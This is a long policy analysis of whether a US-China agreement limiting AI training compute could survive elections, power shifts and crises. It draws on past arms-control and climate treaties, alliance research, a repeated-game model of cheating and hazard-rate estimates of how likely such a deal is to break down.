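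Iran stayed within the limits for another year while it waited for European governments to make up for the renewed American sanctions. In the summer of 2019 it began to exceed the limits one at a time, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. Under the deal, Iran would have needed about a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. In July 2024 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, estimated that it would need one or two weeks.

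Joe Biden wanted to return to the deal and began talks in April 2021. Iran asked for a guarantee that the next president would not leave again, which Biden had no power to give. Iran also elected a more hardline president, Ebrahim Raisi, that June. The talks failed the following year. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and in September the UN sanctions returned.

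A wider war began in late February 2026 with large American and Israeli strikes, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026). In June the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum to end it, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that the IAEA expected its inspectors to return. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that by November they had still not been allowed into the bombed sites. Iran explained that it would not discuss monitoring while Trump kept threatening to attack its nuclear facilities, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*.

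Myrick hesitates to blame the war on the American exit, because nobody can know what would have happened if the United States had stayed. The exit is much easier to blame for the loss of the limits, because Iran kept to them until a year after the United States left.

### The ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty had the support that the Iran deal lacked. The Senate approved it in 1972 by 88 votes to 2. The treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against missiles, so that neither would need ever more missiles to get through the other's defences. The five presidents after Nixon all kept it, and it stayed in force after the Soviet Union broke up.

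By the time George W. Bush took office in January 2001, American support for the treaty had been weakening for almost twenty years. In 1983 Ronald Reagan announced research on a missile shield that the treaty would have forbidden him to deploy. In 1998 North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan. The next year the Senate voted 97 to 3 for a bill that made it American policy to deploy a national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed, and Bill Clinton signed the final version into law. Clinton then asked Russia to amend the treaty so that the United States could build a limited system, and Russia refused. In September 2000, after two failed tests, Clinton left the decision on deployment to the next president.

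Bush had campaigned on building missile defences with or without Russia's consent. He gave notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended six months later. Al Gore, who narrowly lost the 2000 election, favoured a smaller system and would probably have kept negotiating, so the treaty might have lasted several more years, perhaps with an amendment. But he would have faced the same law, the same worry about North Korea and the same Russian position. The election therefore affected when and how abruptly the United States left more than whether the treaty survived in its original form.

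### The Paris Agreement

American membership of the Paris Agreement has depended on which party holds the White House. The United States joined under Obama in 2016, left under Trump, and rejoined under Biden, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. Elections caused these changes, not violations by other countries or unexpected scientific findings.

The negotiators in Paris knew that the US Senate was hostile, so they designed the agreement to avoid a Senate vote. They let countries set their own emissions targets and did not make the targets legally binding. In the last hours of the conference, the American delegation insisted on changing one "shall" to "should" in a clause about rich countries' targets, so that Obama could join without the Senate's approval. The United States' partners accepted a weaker agreement because of American politics, and the next president still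 withdrew from it.

Biden needed only a signature and a thirty-day wait to rejoin the Paris Agreement, but could not get back into the Iran deal after more than a year of talks. The other Paris members had kept the agreement going while the United States was out, and had nothing to undo. Iran had installed better centrifuges, learned to run them, and wanted something in return for giving them up. A compute limit would be more like the Iran deal. If the United States left for a year and Chinese companies trained more powerful models in response, a later president could not reverse that by signing a document.

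Leaving an agreement once can also make a later exit more likely. The political science website Good Authority describes survey experiments on the Paris Agreement in the United States and Argentina. Signals that the government would withdraw weakened public support for the agreement, especially among the withdrawing leader's own supporters. If the same happened with an AI agreement, political parties would end up further apart on it than before the dispute.

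### Agreements that survived

The United States has supported the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, under every president since Reagan. The Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0. Chemical companies such as DuPont could sell substitutes, the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and Reagan's own economic advisers found that the health benefits far exceeded the cost. By the 1990s, a president who opposed the protocol would have gained little by leaving. In 2022 the Senate approved an amendment covering more chemicals by 69 votes to 27, with support from both parties and from the American companies that made the replacements. The case is encouraging, but companies that build frontier AI have no cheap substitute for compute.

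In 1985 Ronald Reagan was still observing the limits in SALT II, a 1979 treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, even though he had called it "fatally flawed" in his winning 1980 campaign. The Senate had never voted on the treaty, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan six months after Jimmy Carter signed it. American law did not require Reagan to respect it, and his supporters wanted it gone. In 1982 he announced that the United States would do nothing to undercut the limits as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint, and in 1985 he decided to dismantle a missile submarine to stay within them.

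The limits barely restricted the United States in those years, since its new weapons were not yet ready in large numbers. The Soviet Union had its production lines running and could have added warheads faster without the limits. By 1986, American bombers carrying new cruise missiles were about to push the total over one of the ceilings. Reagan accused the Soviet Union of cheating, announced in May that the limits would no longer bind the United States, and exceeded that ceiling in November. The treaty would have expired at the end of 1985 in any case. Reagan was president throughout this period and was re-elected in 1984, so a change of leader cannot explain why the United States kept the limits for five years and then dropped them, but the growing restriction on American forces can.

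SALT II was never ratified, and the Senate approved the ABM Treaty almost unanimously, yet SALT II lasted longer under a hostile president than the ABM Treaty did under Bush. This suggests that a new president's attitude to an AI agreement will depend heavily on how much the limit burdens the United States at that moment. A fixed limit on compute would be especially vulnerable to a change of president because it burdens its members more every year.

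### Research on larger numbers of agreements

Famous exits are a poor sample because few people remember the agreements that new governments kept. Political scientists have therefore collected much larger sets of cases, mostly of military alliances. Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, studied 304 alliances between pairs of countries, made from 1816 to 1989. Only 34% ended because a member violated them. Another 25% ended when the members negotiated a replacement, 16% had served their purpose, and 11% ended because a foreign power conquered a member. Alliances were more likely to end early after a large change in a member's system of government, but also after changes in its power, the threats it faced or its other alliances.

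Leeds and Savun looked at changes in how a country is governed, which are much rarer than elections. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) studied ordinary changes of leader. They checked whether countries broke off alliances before their scheduled end after a new leader came to power with support from different groups in society than the previous leader, as when a Democrat follows a Republican. The data covered alliances between pairs of countries from 1919 to 2001. Such changes were associated with more broken alliances in autocracies but made no difference in democracies.

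Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, extended the comparison to votes in the UN General Assembly, economic sanctions and trade. Democracies were again at least as steady as autocracies, except on trade, where new leaders with different supporters changed policy in both. Mattes gives two reasons why democracies are generally steady. A democratic leader needs support from a large part of the population, so two successive leaders usually share many supporters. Legislatures, courts and officials can also obstruct a leader who wants a sharp change. For example, when South Africa's government tried to leave the International Criminal Court, a court there ruled that the government needed parliament's approval.

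These reasons apply only partly to an American president and an AI agreement, since US courts have stayed out of treaty exits. A compute limit would also share the features that make trade policy unstable. Mattes says that voters care about trade and that it has clear winners and losers. Under a compute limit, chip designers, cloud companies and AI developers would lose a great deal of money and could fund a candidate who promised to end it, whereas alliances rarely have such well-financed opponents.

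The older pattern may not continue in the United States. Mattes worries that polarisation leaves fewer voters in the centre and rewards leaders for undoing what the other side did. Before the 2024 election, Myrick asked 4,000 Americans about hypothetical foreign crises, telling half of them that Kamala Harris was president and half that Trump was. People tended to approve of a response from their own party's president and disapprove of the same response from the other party's. A president who left an AI agreement could probably count on similar loyalty. But the survey used invented crises, so it doesn't show how voters would judge a real exit that led to a visible AI race.

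Research suggests that countries rarely leave international organisations. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and more than 500 organisations. They found no rise in recent years and no systematic link with populist or nationalist governments. Countries were more likely to leave when their preferences had diverged from other members' or when their power was declining. About half of those that left came back. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, under Reagan, returned under George W. Bush, left under Trump, returned under Biden, and will leave again on 31 December 2026.

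A US-China compute deal would not appear in this dataset, which covers only formal organisations with at least three members and a permanent secretariat. Good Authority points out that this definition excludes the Paris Agreement and New START. It also excludes the Iran deal. A new president gains little political credit by leaving a body that collects statistics on lead and zinc, so the low rate of withdrawal is weaker evidence about agreements that restrict something a government badly wants.

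Governments carry out only about one in ten of their threats to leave, and many leaders use the threat to renegotiate. In 2018 Trump announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for mail between countries, then obtained lower costs and stayed. A new president might threaten to leave a compute limit to get better terms. The other postal services lost little by waiting to see whether Trump was bluffing, but China would have to decide whether to wait while American companies prepared their training runs. If China started preparing too, the agreement could break down even though the president only wanted to renegotiate it.

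Which party signs an agreement may also affect how long it lasts. *Play the Scramble, Avoid the Backlash?* (2025) examines treaties that protect foreign investors, using data from 1980 to 2020. Left-wing governments signed few of these treaties, and their reluctance helped them get milder terms. The paper reports that developing countries remained satisfied with those terms for longer. By analogy, an AI agreement might last longer if the party more hostile to limits negotiated it. Investment treaties differ greatly from arms control, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

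### American and Chinese policy on AI and chips

A change of president has already reversed US AI policy once, as happened with the Paris Agreement. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of safety tests. The Republican platform of 2024 promised to repeal the order, and Trump did so within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The order required only reporting, which is much less demanding than an agreement to forbid very large training runs.

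Trump kept a part of Biden's AI policy that restricted nobody. Biden's administration had set up the US AI Safety Institute to test models. Trump's administration renamed it in June 2025, and it continued testing them. A new administration that disliked regulation could still use information about what the models could do.

Policy on chip exports has changed more often, and mostly without an election. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, Biden's administration issued a rule to control sales of AI chips to most of the world. Trump's administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. Trump's administration also reversed its own decisions. According to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*, it announced in April 2025 that it would ban sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, allowed them in July in return for 15% of the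 revenue, and later approved the much more powerful H200 for a 25% share. China changed course too, and its internet regulator told Chinese companies not to buy the H20 after Washington had allowed its sale. By November 2026 the American government was tightening export controls again.

Trump's wider China policy changed just as much. He raised tariffs on China to as high as 140% in 2025, then agreed a truce with Xi Jinping that October. The Brookings analysis describes export controls as turning from a fixed security requirement into a possible "deal sweetener", with little public debate. Mattes predicted in 2023 that whoever won the next election would largely continue existing policy towards China, because China was America's main challenger, but this held for only a few months. If one president can change the policy this much with so little resistance, the next can presumably change it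 back, and a compute deal with Trump might not last even until the end of his term.

### The political calendar to 2029

The president has the same power to leave agreements as before the November 2026 midterms, but the Congress that meets in January 2027 will decide whether to pay for inspectors and whether to write a compute limit into domestic law. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, which neither party has held since the 1960s, so a president would need votes from both. Myrick lists technological competition with other great powers among the few subjects on which Republicans and Democrats in Congress still largely agree. This consensus would work against a deal to slow American AI.

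The Chinese Communist Party is due to hold its next congress in autumn 2027. Xi will be 74, and no formal rule prevents him from taking another five-year term as party leader. If he does, China could keep the same leader until 2032, while the United States will have at least one new president by then. China would then look like the steadier partner, but alliance research finds that new leaders in autocracies are less constrained and more likely to break commitments, and Xi's departure could come unexpectedly. In *Balancing International Commitments and Democratic Accountability*, Huikuri and Shim (2025) find that governments already allow for this risk in investment treaties by demanding longer commitment periods from autocratic partners.

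Trump cannot serve another term, so a new US president will take office on 20 January 2029. If Trump has signed a compute deal by then, Republican candidates would find it harder to condemn than one signed by a Democrat. Democrats might support it for safety reasons, or they might oppose it because Trump signed it, as Myrick's survey suggests many of their voters would.

Friedman raises this objection to Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Monitoring can show whether a government has broken its obligations, but it cannot give a later government a reason to keep them. Friedman therefore wants domestic laws that can survive a change of leader, though a later Congress could repeal them.

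China could learn that an agreement was in danger before receiving any formal notice. The first American presidential primaries are due in early 2028, a year before the inauguration. If the leading candidates promised to leave the agreement, Chinese companies would have good reason to start preparing then, while the president who signed it was still in office and complying with it.

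## How shifts in power, crises and technology end agreements

A compute limit agreed between Xi and an American president could fail even if both stayed in office. China's chip industry might catch up, leading China to want better terms. A confrontation over Taiwan might end inspections, or researchers might learn to train dangerous systems with far less compute than the negotiators expected.

### Why a stronger country reopens the bargain

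Political scientists have studied shifts in power mostly to explain wars. War harms even the winner, so two governments that can roughly foresee the result would both do better to agree on it without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why they sometimes fail to. Part of his answer is the commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a bargain but at least one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it later. No court can make a great power keep a promise, so the promise is only as reliable as that power's future reasons for keeping it.

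Fearon's example is Russia before the First World War. Its army was growing, and leaders in Germany and Austria-Hungary feared that a stronger Russia would pursue a pro-Slav policy in the Balkans that could destabilise the Austro-Hungarian empire. Russia might gladly have promised restraint to avoid being attacked before then. But once it was stronger, it would have had every reason to pursue a more aggressive policy, and Austria-Hungary would have had to accept it. Fearon thinks such a deal was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing, though he doubts that this problem alone caused the war. A bargain can fail in this way even if neither side misjudges the other. The declining country attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it never expects its rival to attack.

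Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out that bargaining breaks down when power shifts, within one round, by more than the two sides together save by not fighting. Suppose that both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, and that a war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. The declining side then prefers to fight now if its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If the same rise is spread over many rounds, the two sides can keep adjusting the bargain. Powell also discusses an earlier result of Fearon's, in which a country gives up territory bit by bit and never fights, as long as each piece makes its rival only slightly stronger. But fighting can start when one small piece, such as a mountain pass, brings a sudden jump in power.

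Without an AI agreement, countries are more likely to race than to go to war, but the reasoning is similar. The United States might refuse a limit today because it expects China to demand a larger share of the permitted compute once its chip industry catches up. China has the opposite worry, that the United States will make a sudden breakthrough. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and identifies two obstacles. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a government that has gained overwhelming power, and the people in charge, or their aims, may have changed by then.

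Patell and Guest doubt that overwhelming power of this kind is technically certain, and think rivals will doubt it too, so moderate reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, which also builds on Fearon, is more pessimistic and describes a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the period before one state develops superintelligence. This disagreement depends heavily on how fast AI improves. Gradual progress would leave governments time to renegotiate, whereas an intelligence explosion would resemble Powell's mountain pass.

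### When restraint pays

Even if neither country is growing stronger, each is always tempted to cheat. Game theorists study this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties choose each year between restraint and racing. Let R be a party's yearly payoff if both choose restraint, P if both race, and T if it races while the other chooses restraint. The discount factor d is the value a party places on a payoff next year compared with the same payoff now. The hazard rate h is the chance that outside politics, such as an election or a war elsewhere, ends the agreement within the next year. In the simplest version, called the "grim trigger", both parties race forever once either has cheated.

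A party that restrains itself this year can expect the agreement to survive until next year with probability 1 − h. It also discounts next year's payoff by d, so it values future cooperation at d(1 − h) of its present value. The teaching notes *Repeated Games* similarly treat the discount factor as the probability that there will be another round. Compared with mutual racing, restraint that continues until politics ends it is worth (R − P)/(1 − d(1 − h)), while cheating brings T − P once and nothing afterwards. Restraint pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

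d(1 − h) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

If T = 10, R = 3, P = 0 and d = 0.95, the right-hand side is 0.7. With a hazard rate of 10%, the left-hand side is 0.855, so restraint holds. Restraint is worth about 21 in total, compared with 10 for cheating. As the hazard rate rises, there is less future cooperation to lose, and above about 26% cheating becomes the better choice.

Expecting a breakdown can therefore cause one. If the hazard rate were 30%, outside politics would take more than three years on average to end the agreement, but parties who knew the rate would cheat in the first year. They would also cheat if the real rate were 10% and they wrongly believed it was 30%, and the collapse would then seem to confirm their belief. China could be confident in its own politics and still race because it thought Washington was about to race. Tingley, a political scientist, quotes a similar account of Europe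 before the First World War, in which many Europeans expected that war or a shift in power would soon settle who controlled the continent, and so had little reason to cooperate.

Expecting an agreement to fail can also prevent it from being made. In his 1998 article *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon points out that governments have no reason to negotiate seriously over a deal they expect nobody to keep. The deals they do negotiate seriously are therefore probably easier to enforce than average, which would make harder cases look easier than they are when judged by past agreements. Expecting a deal to last can delay it, because the longer governments expect it to last, the more they gain from better terms and the longer they may hold out for them.

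The result is very sensitive to the gain from cheating, as the same example shows with other values of T:

| Payoff from a year of cheating (T) | Highest hazard rate at which restraint pays |
|---|---|
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 11% |
| 40 | 3% |

In Fearon's 1998 model, a cheater gains only during the delay, T, before the other side detects the cheating and responds. Verification works by shortening that delay, but detection alone may not be enough. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements that build restrictions into AI chips. If one country had secretly learned to get around the restrictions, the other might catch it quickly but still need time to remove the restrictions from its own chips, while the cheater extended its lead.

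The model treats each country as one actor that sees clearly what the other has done, but a real government might mistake a permitted run for a forbidden one or be unable to control its own companies. The model also leaves out how badly the victim of cheating suffers, and a government that feared being cheated might leave at a much lower hazard rate than 26%. Permanent punishment is an extreme assumption too, and cheaters have less to fear if they expect a quick return to normal. Using a similar game with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory*, finds that cooperation needs a discount factor of at least 0.5 if punishment lasts forever and 0.62 if it lasts two rounds, and that one round is never enough.

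Slantchev also analyzes a game with a known last round. Both players cheat in that round because no punishment can follow. Since they will cheat then anyway, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they never cooperate. This would be a problem for agreements with a fixed end date, but Fearon notes that the result no longer holds after small changes to the model, such as adding some uncertainty about when the last round will be. Governments face this uncertainty when they think they might renew an agreement.

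A more serious omission is that one act of cheating might decide the contest permanently. Fearon compares this situation to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to be neighbours, the threat of retaliation deters neither of them, because a dead man cannot retaliate. Similarly, if the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the other permanently, the prospect of future cooperation would not restrain it. The other country could protect itself only by catching the project before it was finished.

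### Japan and the Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build battleships at great expense. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. They agreed to scrap ships, stop building nearly all new battleships for ten years, and cap the total tonnage of each fleet. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of capital ships, the largest class of warship, and Japan 315,000, a ratio of five to three. Japan's chief negotiator, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the smaller number because he thought Japan could not win a building race against a much richer country. Japan also gained a ban on new American and British fortifications in much of the western Pacific.

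The limits on battleships held for most of the treaty's life, but the navies competed by building ships it restricted less. They built many large cruisers just under the 10,000-ton limit, until a second treaty in 1930 capped those too. Many Japanese officers found their country's lower ratio humiliating, and the 1930 treaty made them angrier. In 1931 Japan's army seized Manchuria in northern China, and in 1933 Japan announced that it would leave the League of Nations. By then, opponents of the limits were taking over the Japanese navy's leadership.

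American shipbuilding plans gave Japan another reason to leave the treaty. The United States had not built all the ships the treaty allowed, so the actual ratio between the two navies was better for Japan than five to three. In March 1934 Congress authorised the navy to build up to the limits. In talks in London later that year, Japan demanded the same upper limit for every navy. The Americans replied, in a statement printed in the *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), that countries should have equal security, which did not require equal armaments.

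Japan asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none would. It gave notice alone on 29 December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later. Senior naval officers celebrated and radioed the news to their squadrons, according to *To Be Renounced*, a newspaper report from Tokyo in Papers Past. American officials could hardly object on legal grounds, since Hull (1934), the US secretary of state, acknowledged in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State* that any nation may decline to renew a treaty. In a statement in the State Department's records, Japan promised that it had "no intention whatever to proceed to naval aggrandisement", but it was already designing the Yamato class of battleships.

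Japan's exit only partly fits the commitment problem. Japan wanted a better bargain, but it was not overtaking the United States. Katō had been right about the building race. In July 1940 Congress authorised expanding the American navy by about 70%, which Japan could not match. A government can leave an agreement because it overestimates its prospects, or because the people who would gain from a race have won the argument at home. A compute limit would face the same danger if Chinese or American leaders became too confident that they could win a race.

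### New START

The New START treaty broke down in stages. Signed in 2010, it limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed 18 on-site inspections a year. Both countries met the limits by the 2018 deadline. In early 2021, days before the treaty was due to expire, Biden and Putin extended it by five years. Relations were already poor, but neither government wanted to lose the limits.

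Russia invaded Ukraine a year later. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, complaining that Washington wanted to inspect Russian nuclear bases while helping Ukraine attack them. Quincy Institute's *Strategic Prudence and Extending New START*, a brief that argued for keeping the limits, says Russia stopped inspections and data exchanges but said it would stay within the treaty's limits, and the United States did the same. Satellites could still count missiles and bombers, but it was much harder to tell how many warheads they carried. The State Department thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

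The treaty permitted only one extension. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the main limits for another year if the United States did too. Trump told the *New York Times* in January 2026, "If it expires, it expires", and said he wanted a better agreement that included more countries. Public opinion was not an obstacle to accepting the offer, since 91% of Americans in a poll that month wanted their government to negotiate a new deal that would maintain or lower the limits. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026) records that Trump declined the offer and the treaty expired on 5 February.

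China's growing arsenal did much to weaken American interest in the treaty. New START limited only the United States and Russia, while China had about 500 warheads in 2024 and might have more than 1,000 by 2030, according to US estimates. Trump wanted China to join new talks, but China refused because the American and Russian arsenals were still several times larger than its own. New weapons were also a problem. Russia had developed a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone that the treaty did not cover, and said they were a response to American missile defences. When Putin made his offer, he warned that American interceptors in space could upset the balance.

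A year before the expiry, Albertson (2025), in *Life After New START*, called an informal promise to keep the limits an "unstable equilibrium". He thought Russia would be tempted to threaten to exceed them whenever it wanted Washington's attention. He also explained that inspections could not continue without a treaty, because Russian secrecy law would block the exchange of data and the United States would not admit Russian military inspectors to its bases. An AI agreement could lose its inspectors in the same way, even if both leaders wanted to keep the limit for a while. Albertson expected a slow nuclear build-up because extra warheads and launchers take years to prepare, but two countries with large datacentres could start racing on AI much sooner.

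### The talks that China suspended in 2022

A crisis can interrupt cooperation on unrelated issues. In August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan despite warnings from China, which claims the island as its territory. Three days after she landed, China cancelled three sets of talks between the US and Chinese militaries and suspended cooperation in five other areas, including climate change and illegal drugs. President Biden had not arranged the visit and had said publicly that the US military thought it was a bad idea.

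The climate talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in Bali that November. The military talks took much longer to resume, partly because relations worsened again in February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that it said was spying. Biden and Xi agreed to restore them only in November 2023, fifteen months after the suspension. In July 2024 China halted new talks on nuclear arms control, this time over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

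China probably chose these talks because the United States valued them, especially the military ones. Inspections under an AI agreement would be even more valuable to withhold, and harder to resume than talks. After fifteen months without inspections, American inspectors would have to work out where thousands of Chinese chips had been and what they had been used for, and China would have the same questions about chips in American datacentres. If either country feared the answers, it might prefer to leave the inspections suspended.

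### What is different about AI

The United States has a small lead over China in AI. Finke assumes the best American models are around seven months ahead. A low compute limit would remove much of the value of that lead, because the same limit would apply to both countries. In Fearon's 1998 model, lopsided agreements are harder to enforce because the party with the worse terms has more reason to cheat. China, for its part, would object to terms that preserved America's advantage in chips. The small gap also makes delays in detection dangerous. If American companies stopped advancing while a secret Chinese project continued at the usual pace, the project would catch up in seven months and be five months ahead after a year.

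Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for training. Suppose they halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. A system that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take less than 10²⁴ after seven years, which is under the limit in MIRI's draft, so a country could build it without breaking the rules. Tightening the limit contains the danger but requires the parties to give up more each time. It also increases the gain from cheating, because a small hidden cluster can achieve more. In the example above, a hazard rate of 10% is low enough while T is 10, but it becomes too high once T passes about 21. An agreement could therefore become unstable even if its members' politics did not change.

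Besides banning some research, the draft would let officials adjust the limits quickly. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, an urgent change could take effect immediately for 30 days unless the agreement's council objected. Amending a treaty takes far longer. But a government could end up bound by much stricter limits than it had accepted, so it might leave because officials have this power.

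Companies inside each country would push against the limits. Finke notes that at the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they would favour slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Their support for a slower pace may depend on their competitors slowing down too. The MIRI team expects companies in countries outside the agreement to offer cheaper services, because they would not pay for compliance, and companies inside it to lobby their governments in response. Banning imports of those services could protect companies in member countries but lead to further trade disputes.

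Countries outside the agreement could also make its limits look like a handicap, as China did with New START, which limited only the United States and Russia. The MIRI team says this might happen if researchers moved abroad, members ran secret projects in places without inspectors, or outsiders improved their algorithms until they needed far fewer chips. It thinks a country with little compute would need many years to overcome its disadvantage through research alone. In the meantime, members could deny outsiders new chips, and the chips outsiders already had would wear out or become obsolete. This argument is fairly strong as long as the coalition includes the United States, China and the main chipmaking countries, but much weaker if one of them leaves.

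Taiwan is the most dangerous place for a crisis because TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips there. A blockade or war would probably end inspections, as Pelosi's visit ended military talks, and would also change the value of each country's existing chips. If deliveries stopped, the country with the larger stock could keep its advantage for years, and both might hesitate to leave any chips idle or under joint control. China would lose Taiwan's chips too, but if it had built up its own production by then, it might gain on the United States very quickly. Powell associates such rapid shifts in power with war. A shortage would also slow AI progress, so the overall effect on the race is hard to predict.

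### Whether AI suits arms control at all

Some analysts think an AI agreement would be worthless from the start. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue this in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They expect China to sign and cheat, while American courts and agencies would hold American companies to the rules. They think China would welcome a slowdown because it is behind. They also think verification is nearly impossible, since the same model can switch from drafting a legal brief to drafting a phishing campaign with "no inspectable change in inventory". According to an endnote, Claude, Anthropic's AI system, wrote most of the part that contains this last argument.

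Muhammad Amir makes a milder case in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. He accepts nuclear arms control as a model for warning channels and agreed red lines, but thinks nobody can inspect an AI model the way they can inspect a reactor. He therefore prefers rules that benefit each country whatever its rival does, such as keeping humans in charge of lethal force. A country that follows such a rule loses nothing if its rival cheats, so the commitment problem barely arises. But such rules would not slow the development of superintelligence.

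The argument about legal briefs and phishing applies to a treaty that regulates how people use AI. A compute limit instead restricts very large training runs, which are hard to hide, and inspectors can look for them without knowing how anyone will later use the model. Dodge and Hochberg's own proposals partly rely on monitoring compute. They want strict American controls on chips, including those already sold and those that Chinese companies rent through the cloud. Nobody could enforce these controls without tracking where the chips are and who uses them.

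Evidence that chip export controls are being evaded is a problem for any agreement, because inspectors would have to begin with an inventory that nobody could be sure was complete. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. Hidden chips matter more if the agreement sets a low limit on training compute. A thousand hidden H100s would need about eight years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, but only about a month for one of 10²⁴.

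Dodge and Hochberg's best historical argument is about the response to cheating. Other governments knew Germany was violating the limits placed on its military after the First World War but did not act. If American inspectors found a forbidden training run in China, the president would have to decide within weeks whether to threaten China, resume racing or accept an excuse. A president who badly wanted to preserve the agreement might accept the excuse.

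## How likely a breakdown is

Eli Lifland, who wrote the AI Futures Project's Plan A with five others, estimates a 35 to 40% chance that the deal it proposes would break down within five years, with wide error bars. He attributes about half of that risk to the deal dissolving and half to it being severely impaired. According to Friedman, the group's estimate for the first ten years is roughly 48%.

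These figures assume that the United States and China have already made the deal, which the authors think is unlikely. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that their estimates of the chance that Plan A happens at all range from 3% to 15%.

The authors have given these totals and some of their reasons in public comments, and left the full estimates to a supplement on what they call "deal decline". Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of Plan A's text, names his precedents in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026): the nuclear treaties START and New START, which together held for a few decades, and the Iran nuclear deal, which lasted barely two years. Precedents this different fit almost any forecast, though they do make a figure near 50% over ten years look reasonable.

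The paper estimates only about a 10% chance that a secret project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, so it treats political decline as a much greater worry than successful cheating.

### Yearly rates

The five-year and ten-year figures are easier to compare as annual hazard rates. If the hazard rate h is the same every year, an agreement survives t years with probability (1 − h)ᵗ. Lifland's lower figure leaves a 65% chance of surviving five years, so h is 1 − 0.65^(1/5), or about 8%. His upper figure gives about 10%, and the ten-year figure gives about 6%. These rates cover breakdown from any cause, including cheating.

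Small differences in the yearly rate add up over a decade or two:

| Constant hazard rate | Survives 5 years | Survives 10 years | Survives 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 82% | 66% | 44% |
| 6% | 73% | 54% | 29% |
| 8% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

No single row fits both of the group's estimates. If the risk in the first five years continued unchanged, 58 to 64% of such deals would break down within ten years, well above the group's estimate of 48%. For both estimates to be right, the hazard rate would have to fall to about 3 or 4% a year in the second five years, which is less than half the rate in the first five years in most versions of the calculation.

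The fall may not be real, because Lifland's range is his own rough guess and the ten-year figure may come from a different calculation. A five-year risk of 28% would match the ten-year figure with no fall, and 28% could easily be within his margin of error.

### Would the risk really fall?

The average yearly risk among surviving agreements can fall even if no agreement becomes safer with age. Suppose half of all agreements are fragile, with a 20% chance of breaking down each year, and half are sturdy, with a 1% chance, and nobody can tell which are which at signing. The average risk in the first year is 10.5%. Fragile agreements tend to fail sooner, so about three-quarters of those left after five years are sturdy, and by the eleventh year the average risk is down to 3%. Overall, 36% of the agreements break down within five years and 49% within ten, which is very close to the AI Futures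 Project's figures. The inputs are invented, but the example shows that the group's two figures can be consistent without assuming that politics will be more favorable in the 2030s.

There are also reasons to expect a particular deal to get safer over time. Monitoring would be weakest in the first years. Friedman points out that Plan A needs about 99% of the world's AI compute declared and fitted with monitoring equipment within about three years, and many of the systems this requires don't exist yet. Monitoring should improve later. In a discussion of the plan, one of its authors at the AI Futures Project said that by 2040 lie detectors and better ways to verify AI work would make governments very confident that nobody was running a secret project. Lifland guesses that more advanced AI would help develop technology that stabilises the deal, but adds that AI progress could also destabilise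 it.

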